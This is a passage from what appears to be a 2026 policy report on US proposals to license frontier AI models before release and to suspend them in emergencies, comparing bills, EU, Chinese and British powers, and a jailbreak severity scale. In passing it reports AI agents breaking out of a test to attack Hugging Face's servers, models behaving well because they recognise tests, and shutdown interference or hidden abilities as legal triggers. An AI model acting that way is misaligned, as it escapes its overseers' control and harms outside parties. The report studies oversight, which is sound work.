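| Aircraft | Hours, once a regulator decides | Usually, but less reliably for new software | A few large companies | Very hard |
| Medicines | Sales can stop in a day; stock may remain with pharmacies and patients | Yes for common side effects; often not for rare or slow ones | Hundreds of companies | Possible, but needs a laboratory and a factory |
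| Encryption software | Impossible once people have copies | Tests can measure its strength, but not who will use it | Hundreds of companies, and individual programmers | Almost effortless |
| Early gene research | Perhaps impossible if a harmful organism spread | Yes, in sealed laboratories | Relatively few laboratories at first | Fairly easy for trained biologists |
| Hosted frontier model | Hours | For some abilities; poorly for effects on users over time | A few companies | Hard without the weights, though rivals can distill some abilities |

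A hosted model is closest to an aircraft on most of these measures, but publishing its weights makes it much more like encryption software. A regulator could therefore reasonably use something like aviation's directives while the model stays on the company's servers, but would face a much harder decision before the company publishes the weights.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest on testing. Engineers understand metal fatigue well enough to specify what a wing must withstand, although they still missed the flaws in MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Nobody can yet write an equally precise standard for a model's behaviour. Approval in advance would therefore be weaker evidence that a model is safe, which is a reason to rely on it less. Relying on suspension is also a concern, because officials would have no agreed standard for deciding when to suspend a model or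 let it return.

The ability to recall products faster would have done little to shorten the worst delays in these histories. The FAA could have grounded the MAX within hours at any time after the Lion Air crash, and Merck could have stopped selling Vioxx just as quickly, but they spent months or years deciding whether the evidence was good enough. By contrast, officials forced Fable 5 offline first, and most of the review of the evidence came afterwards.

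## Should governments license powerful models before release?

Ten days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials a way to examine such models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out licensing. By December 2026, six companies had promised the White House to hire outside safety auditors, and members of Congress had written several bills that would let the government stop a release. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closest to licensing because it would require approval before any advanced model could be released.

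### The June order and the September accord

The June 2 order gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to set the level of ability that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision on that level. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers this choice significant because it gives an intelligence agency the lead role in evaluating commercial products. Since the criteria are secret, a company may not know in advance whether its model meets them, and the public can't comment on them as it could on an ordinary rule.

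A participating developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. It can then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can help choose those partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days because the partners receive the model first. Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

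Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become mandatory in practice once most of an industry has joined, because a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. Most of the leading American developers have now joined such a scheme. On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines followed in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will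 aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments makes a release depend on what an auditor finds.

The task force may yet recommend something stronger. It adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers to report on the risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and on how to keep control of models.

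### Does voluntary review already work as approval?

The Center for American Progress called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in the summer. In December, the journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Anthropic promised officials early access to its models after the Commerce Department had shown that it could take them offline with a letter. Neither company was legally required to do so, but both had reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

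A licence also protects the company that holds it. Anthropic and the officials disagree about whether the government had approved Fable 5, and neither side had a document that settled the matter. Under a licensing law, officials would normally have had to state their grounds for revoking approval, and the company could have challenged those grounds.

The current arrangement therefore puts companies under much of the pressure that a licence would, without giving them a decision they can rely on or appeal against. The pressure is probably strongest on a company that needs government contracts or has just quarrelled with the White House, and it hardly affects a foreign developer that publishes its weights. A law could make the burden more equal, which may be why some of the companies have asked for one.

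### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

On June 10, two days before the order against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for binding regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he wanted compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that does AI research by itself. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs. If a model did not meet high safety standards, he wrote, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

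Four months later Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would limit government power much more tightly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the developer and its models, and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

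The Commerce Department could not block the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

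The draft shifts the burden of proof, although Anthropic says it contains the same proposals the company has advocated since June. In Amodei's essay, a model that fails to meet the standard stays off the market, whereas the draft allows release unless the government can prove an imminent danger. Imminence is also a poor test for a decision made before release, because a model that nobody outside the company can use may not pose an imminent risk until the day it comes out.

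Hashim attributes the change to Anthropic's treatment by a "capricious executive branch". He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company now fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. That may be true, but the fear is not unreasonable, because on June 12 Anthropic lacked the protection of a judge who owed Commerce no deference. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said it would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

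OpenAI published its own plan on June 3, the day after the executive order. Developers would have to submit models to CAISI, but CAISI couldn't block them, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology says the plan would also write several states' AI laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. OpenAI's position has softened since 2023, when, according to CSIS, the company openly advocated licensing.

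A test that can't block a release would be more useful if officials could also suspend a hosted model. They would already have the results on the day of release. If those results were bad enough, they could suspend the model at once, without waiting for a company such as Amazon to find the problem and call the White House.

### The bills in Congress

Three senators were drafting a bill in September: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters learned from two Senate aides and two other people. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could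 challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

The House has moved faster. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. CAISI would have decided how much risk was acceptable, and independent organisations would have judged whether developers met that standard. If an organisation found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to act, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the draft.

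The two representatives introduced the core of this draft on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models would have to publish a report on each model's abilities and risks when they release it. Larger developers would also have to write and follow a public safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it.

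The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation with a federal licence, so it would license the testers rather than the models. The verifier could see the company's records at any time, and would assess whether its precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that standard, a more useful model could carry more risk. The verifier would also have to estimate benefits, which is closer to a political judgement than to an engineering test.

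A failed assessment would not automatically stop a release under the July text. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, who could then issue an emergency order. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three main bills, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

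Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of licensing. A company would need approval before each release, and independent organisations would examine advanced models for a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Schiff announced the bill on December 3, after arguing in September that Congress should require every AI company to accept independent monitors (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

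The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put the government's own testers inside AI companies to check models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Maloy, the only Republican among the three, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

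| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | Standard | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Models above a secret level of hacking ability | The government, if the developer agrees | Classified benchmarks | Nobody, under the order itself |
| OpenAI's plan | Frontier models | CAISI | None that a model has to pass | Nobody |
| Anthropic's October draft | Frontier models | Evaluators that register with Commerce | No imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
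| Senate draft, September | The most capable models | Undecided | A duty to design against catastrophes | The government |
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; verifiers for the largest developers only | Licensed private verifiers | In the July text, benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The regulator's approval | The regulator, by withholding approval |
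| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government staff inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | The Commerce Secretary |

The proposals also differ on what happens when officials are slow. OpenAI's plan would let a company release a model without waiting for a late tester, while a pure licensing rule would make the company wait however long the tester takes. Another bill would create an AI Safety Board and give it access to a model for 45 days, compared with 30 days under the executive order.

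The proposals differ in when and how a company could challenge an order. Anthropic's draft puts the court hearing before any order, and the Senate draft puts it afterwards. Under the July FRONTIER text, a company can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify an emergency order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If SAFE passed, the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 only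 weeks after Opus 4.8, so several generations of models could come out before the tests began.

### Limits on how fast companies develop AI

A release licence takes effect at the end of development, but agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. Concern about what happens inside companies has grown as AI does more of the work of AI research. If a model can design and train a better one, which then does the same, the models' abilities could grow faster than people can check them. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Switching off public access would not slow it, because the company could still use the model internally for this work.

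In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by Rep. Whitesides's office, would respond by having CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research, but it would not give officials the power to slow developers down.

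SAFE would give them that power. CAISI could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on what goes into development, which would presumably include computing power. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September goes much further and would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

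Any limit on the growth of abilities needs a way to measure them. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested a measure called perplexity, which comes from how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, where the model gave the word that actually came next a probability p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the formula is

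perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Measuring perplexity takes little computation, and a developer can do it during training, before anyone has used the model.

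Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He wrote that a perplexity limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

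Kaplan's objection is serious, because a limit that companies can meet without becoming safer may be worse than no limit. Limits on computing power would be easier to check, although better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips. Requiring people to approve each important step in AI research would not depend on a single score, but officials would need to be inside the company to see whether the approvers were really reading what they approved.

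### The case for approval before release

The main argument for licensing is that some harms can't be undone, however quickly a model is withdrawn. Supporters can think such harms are unlikely and still favor licensing, because the permanent loss could be large enough to justify it.

Supporters of licensing also argue that competition gives even careful companies a reason to hurry. If every company has to wait, none falls behind by being careful. Voluntary commitments can't ensure this reliably, because the company that would gain most by breaking them is the most tempted to do so.

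Supporters also distrust companies' judgement of their own products. Jacobs points out that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". A letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) makes the same complaint. Its signatories, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, want binding government standards and independent testing of models before companies use them internally as well as before release.

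Of the measures in these proposals, testing before internal use is the most relevant to the Hugging Face incident. It might not have prevented the break-in, which happened during a test. But government staff inside OpenAI could have seen the same warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, and they would have had no product schedule to protect. The government staff might also have missed the warnings, as the company's own experts did.

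### Delay and overworked testers

The most common objection is delay, because officials would need to test many models. If the rules covered five companies that each released a new model every two months, officials would have 30 reviews a year. At 30 days each, two or three would be under way at any time. The June House draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to LawAI, a legal research group. If CAISI spent all of it on reviews, each would get about $3.3 million. That may be enough for a hacking test on a simulated network, but the best specialists can earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

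Reviewing updates would add to the work of licensing. If every change to a model needed approval, licensing could delay repairs as well as new abilities. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks, and waiting another month for permission to use it would have made nobody safer. The July FRONTIER text leaves officials to write a rule on which modifications count as substantial. A sensible rule would let a company add safeguards at once and report them afterwards.

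Supporters can reply that a fixed deadline solves most of the problem. US drug law had one before 1962. A company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA stepped in, and the FDA could extend the wait to at most 180 days. But an overworked tester will miss deadlines, and the model that comes out untested may be the most complicated one. The deadline could instead lead to a limited release, with a hosted model going to a few thousand customers while the tests continued. If officials were slow, the company would lose some sales but could still bring the model to market.

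### Large companies and their rivals

When Amodei called for compulsory testing, Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. The concern is reasonable because a company with thousands of employees, unlike a start-up, can set aside a team to deal with regulators.

The July FRONTIER text exempts small companies from its most expensive duties. Only a developer with revenue above $5 billion that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years needs a verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an essay in favour of the bill, estimates that the requirement covers about five companies. Rules like these burden the leading companies more than the firms trying to catch up.

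The thresholds also leave gaps. The requirement for a verifier applies only to developers that pass both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a start-up that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and had not yet sold anything would escape it. The start-up would also escape the yearly audit, which begins at revenue of $50 million. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though they would need to lower them if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, as they probably will. A test of what a model can do, like the NSA's, would avoid this problem, but a company could not know whether the rules applied until it had built and tested the model.

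The executive order could also favour large companies because, as Ropes & Gray notes, the trusted partners who receive a model early may gain an advantage over competitors who have to wait. For example, a bank that officials helped select could use a new model to repair its software a month before its rivals.

### Political favouritism

An official who can refuse a licence can punish a company without issuing an order, by delaying the decision. This objection carries more weight after June 2026, because all three main bills would have the Commerce Department run the approval system, and the commerce secretary signed the order against a company that the administration was already fighting. The NSA's criteria are also classified, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply them equally. Some secrecy is justified because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to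 pass them, but officials could publish the standard and still keep the questions secret.

One reply is to have more than one enforcer. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that state attorneys general would share enforcement of the June draft with the federal government, so that no single authority could let the whole system fail. If the federal government were too friendly to a company, a state could still sue the company. But shared enforcement would not protect a company that Washington disliked, because a state can't approve a model that a federal regulator has refused.

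That company needs a deadline, written reasons and a judge. The July FRONTIER text provides much of this protection for emergency orders by putting the burden of proof on the Secretary. A licence makes this protection harder to provide, because a court can cancel an order quickly but will hesitate to declare an untested model safe. The court could at least order the regulator to decide by a certain date. The judges in the Bernstein encryption case counted the lack of a firm deadline among the faults that made the old export licences unconstitutional.

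### Weak tests

A licence is only as reliable as the test it is based on, and models increasingly behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. A weak licence could do harm, because customers and officials may become less careful once a model has government approval. The Boeing 737 MAX had a valid safety certificate when two of the planes crashed.

It matters a good deal who does the testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose its own licensed verifier, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains, but Commerce would set minimum qualifications and require verifiers to be independent of their clients. Anthropic's draft has no such standards and would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest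 price. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the testing at first, because there is not yet a private market of independent testers, and hand some of it over if a healthy market develops. This seems right for the next few years, provided Congress pays for enough staff.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a single model is a poor target for regulation. Modern AI products combine several models with other software, and their abilities increasingly depend on that software and the computing power behind it. OpenAI's repeat of its July test supports this, because the models were far less likely to break into infrastructure once ChatGPT's surrounding software was in place. Testers need to examine both the model and the product, because testing only the bare model would have led a regulator to judge the public product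 far too harshly, while testing only the product might have missed what the model could do when others used it outside ChatGPT.

Supporters of licensing can still argue for testing models before release. British and American officials measured Kimi K3's hacking abilities well enough to rank it against its rivals. Tests are good at showing that a model can do something dangerous, but much worse at showing that it never will. A regulator could therefore reasonably block a release because of a bad result, but should not treat a good result as proof of safety or let it protect a company from a later suspension.

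### Foreign rivals

Opponents also warn that licensing would help China. If the best Chinese open-weight models are three to six months behind the best American models, a 30-day review would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead.

That calculation is too pessimistic for a rule that covers only release. While officials tested a finished model, the company could use it internally to build the next one, so its research would not have to stop. The company would lose a month of sales, and its customers would lose a month of use. SAFE could also slow the research itself, because it requires tests before internal use as well. But the danger of runaway AI research also comes from internal use, so Congress can't avoid that slowdown without giving up much of the protection.

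The rival models are harder to deal with. The July FRONTIER text applies to any developer in interstate or foreign commerce, so it could cover a Chinese company that sells to Americans. But an American licensing requirement cannot stop that company from publishing its weights in China. Foreign developers may also refuse to join the voluntary scheme, because they would have to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

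Licensing American models would still have some benefit while they are ahead, because keeping their strongest hacking abilities from attackers for a few months gives defenders time to fix their software. After that, the licence would mostly restrict honest customers.

### What a licence adds when a model can be withdrawn

If officials can switch off a hosted model within hours, a licence is useful mainly for preventing the model from giving help whose effects a shutdown can't undo, such as instructions for a biological weapon. The regulator then mainly needs to check a few specific abilities and the safeguards around them, which takes less time than judging whether a model is safe in general.

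A licence also matters more when a model can't be withdrawn. The July FRONTIER text sorts developers by computing power, revenue and spending, so a company would have the same duties for a hosted model as for an open-weight one, even though it could correct a mistake only with the hosted model. Congress could require a short test before a hosted release and a much more demanding one before a company publishes weights. The longest delay would then apply to models that can't be withdrawn, but it would also affect the people who benefit most from open models, including researchers and small companies that can't afford hosted ones.

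Finally, a compulsory test would leave a dated record of what the model could do and which safeguards the testers had tried. In June, officials and Anthropic argued about whether anyone had seriously examined Fable 5 before its release, and what they had concluded. With such a record, officials who received Amazon's report could have checked whether it contained anything new, and Anthropic would have known which result it had to restore to get its model back.

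## How should an emergency power to suspend a model be designed?

Tests before release will miss some dangers, so officials also need a lawful way to stop a model that people already use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no power designed for this and relied on export controls. Members of Congress have since proposed several such powers, the European Commission gained one in August, and Chinese regulators already have a broad one. The American proposals differ most on whether officials must wait until something has gone wrong and on how soon a court can review their decision.

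### The Kill Switch bill

On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make AI companies keep an off switch and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down. A company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, according to Roll Call, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day.

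Companies can already switch off the models they host, as Anthropic demonstrated in June. The bill would make DHS consider requiring finer controls, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill doesn't require companies to practise any of this. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for companies' risk managers, Bureau of AI sensibly asks whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure. A yearly drill would cost little and might reveal that a hospital's software stops working when the model is switched off.

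DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. An incident would qualify if the model interfered with an instruction to shut it down, hid its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursued a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage would also count.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as covering any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill is narrower. DHS could act on a warning sign in the model's own behaviour before anyone was hurt, but not on strong evidence that people were about to misuse the model. If testers found that a public model would explain how to make a biological weapon, DHS could not issue an order on that finding alone.

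The bill might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in happened during structured testing, which the bill exempts, though DHS could have answered that the agents left the test when they attacked another company's servers. The bill is also aimed at technology that a company offers to others, and the main model involved had never had any customers. The sponsors introduced the bill a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but the text is dated July 13, three days before the disclosure, so the drafters presumably didn't have the incident in mind. They could fix both problems by covering internal use and any test that affects outside systems.

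### The FRONTIER and SAFE emergency orders

Section 8 of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a much more detailed power. Representative Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July text is still useful because it deals with most of the problems that came up in June.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's summary explains that this means a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute materially to the harm in one of these ways:

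- by giving help with a cyber, biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon that is not otherwise publicly available;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary could act before any harm occurred. An order could also stop a company from developing a model or using it internally, even if the model has no customers.

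The power has two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary must first warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. A final order requires a written finding and supporting facts. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Once a provisional order has expired, the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

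The SAFE AI draft would also let the Commerce Secretary halt a model. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes this power as a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The bill's sponsors released an outline on November 19 and the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The emergency power would begin long before the rest of the bill, so at first the Secretary could halt models without any federal standards for judging them, much as Lutnick could in June.

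### Suspension in the EU, China and Britain

The European Commission's power to request a model's withdrawal, under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, took effect on August 2, 2026, seven weeks after the American order. If a provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a provider's promised repairs legally binding.

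A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, which is almost as long as the suspension of Fable 5 lasted. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The provider can go to the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force unless a judge suspends it. Article 93 sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage that must be at stake, and no expiry date for a withdrawal.

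China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to correct a violation, and to suspend the service if the provider refuses or the regulators consider the case serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so a company could presumably keep using a suspended model internally. Regulators can often keep a service off the market without a suspension order, by withholding its registration.

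Britain has mostly relied on general laws. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act 2023, but that law mainly concerns illegal content and harm to children. In a grave emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations that prohibit particular activities. Parliament must approve these regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days. Ministers must also show that ordinary law would be too slow or ineffective. They did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they seem very unlikely to use it over a disputed jailbreak.

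The two American bills and the EU law differ in ways that would have mattered in June:

| | Kill Switch bill | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must establish | A listed incident has occurred | There is an imminent catastrophic risk | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who decides | The Homeland Security Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | The European Commission |
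| Does the company get a hearing first? | No | It gets notice and a chance to respond, unless there is no time | Normally |
| When the order expires | No set date | After 45 days, or 90 days for a final order | No set date |
| When a court can review it | At once | Generally only after a final order | At once |

### What should trigger an order, and how much proof is enough?

Requiring an incident before officials can suspend a model protects companies from orders based on speculation, but it is a poor rule for harms that happen once and can't be undone, because the first incident may be the disaster itself. FRONTIER's test of imminent risk suits those harms better, though it gives officials a lot of discretion. Bureau of AI criticises recent proposals in California and Congress for assuming that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe, but not specifying what evidence would show one.

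The thresholds in these bills matter less than whom officials have to convince. Anthropic's October draft uses much the same thresholds as FRONTIER, and Bot Mutiny notes that California's AI laws contain similar language. But FRONTIER lets the Secretary act first. Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge in Washington, DC, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim argues that this draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

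None of these thresholds would cover a chatbot that did a small amount of harm to each of a million people, because the harm would not come from a single incident. That seems acceptable for an emergency power, since a regulator usually has time to deal with slow harms through normal procedures.

The longer a suspension lasts, the more proof officials should need. Suppose, with invented figures, that taking a model offline costs its users $10 million a day, and that the feared attack would do an average of $500 million of harm a day if the danger is real. Suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 2%. A credible report from Amazon could justify a suspension on the first day. By the third week, customers might be rebuilding their software on other models, raising the cost to $50 million a day. The chance would then have to be above 10%, and officials would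 have had time to investigate whether the danger is real.

FRONTIER follows this logic by requiring more evidence at the second stage, but 45 days is a long time to keep a model offline on a preliminary determination. In June, Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence in a little over two weeks. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and one issued without notice to the other side normally expires after 14 days. Fourteen days would be a reasonable first limit for a model suspension, perhaps with one short extension if the tests aren't finished.

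Under the FRONTIER text, the Secretary must include a technical assessment with a final finding only if the Secretary has already published methods for such assessments. A Secretary who never published any methods would never have to do the assessment. Congress could close this gap by setting a deadline for publication.

### Anthropic's scale for judging jailbreaks

One such method could come from the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The June 30 proposal describes low and high scores on each of its four criteria.

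| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same thing | The jailbreak would greatly speed up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

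The first two criteria measure what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, and the other two measure how soon it could cause trouble. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. Its example is one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also said it would create a team to watch for reports around the clock and invite outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a site where people report security flaws.

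The June proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores, which is difficult. Suppose each criterion is worth 0 to 3 points. One jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, but it works for many tasks, succeeds on the first try, and is widely available online. It scores 0, 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 9. Another gives experts a powerful new ability, but it works for only one kind of attack, takes a lot of work, and is known to few people. It scores 3, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 5. Adding the scores makes the harmless jailbreak look worse, and multiplying them gives both jailbreaks zero, which doesn't distinguish between them.

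It would make more sense to look at capability gain first and, if that score is high, to use the other criteria only to judge how urgent the problem is. Even then, a low discoverability score could be misleading, because a hostile intelligence service could do great damage with a hard-to-discover technique that it alone knew.

Judging by Anthropic's comparison tests, Amazon's technique would have scored low on capability gain. It might have scored fairly high on discoverability, since other companies reportedly found it within days. The most important comparison, running the same requests through several weaker models, probably takes hours, so officials could have finished it before the weekend was over.

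The obvious objection is that AI companies would be writing the test for their own products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models, so they would lose business if a high score led to a suspension. As Jacobs puts it, "No industry gets to police itself". A scale's definitions can also favour companies. If it compares a jailbroken model with "existing tools", each new model looks safer when other companies have already released something just as dangerous.

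Companies see far more jailbreaks than officials do, and a shared vocabulary would have helped in June, when the two sides used the same word for very different things. Anthropic says it wants rules written into strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The best arrangement would let companies help write the criteria, while CAISI does its own scoring and the government decides which scores justify an order. CAISI should publish the criteria before it needs them, because any scale written during a dispute will look designed to produce a particular answer.

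The scale also covers only jailbreaks, so a suspension law would need separate criteria for loss of control and stolen weights. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face without anyone jailbreaking them.

### Who should decide?

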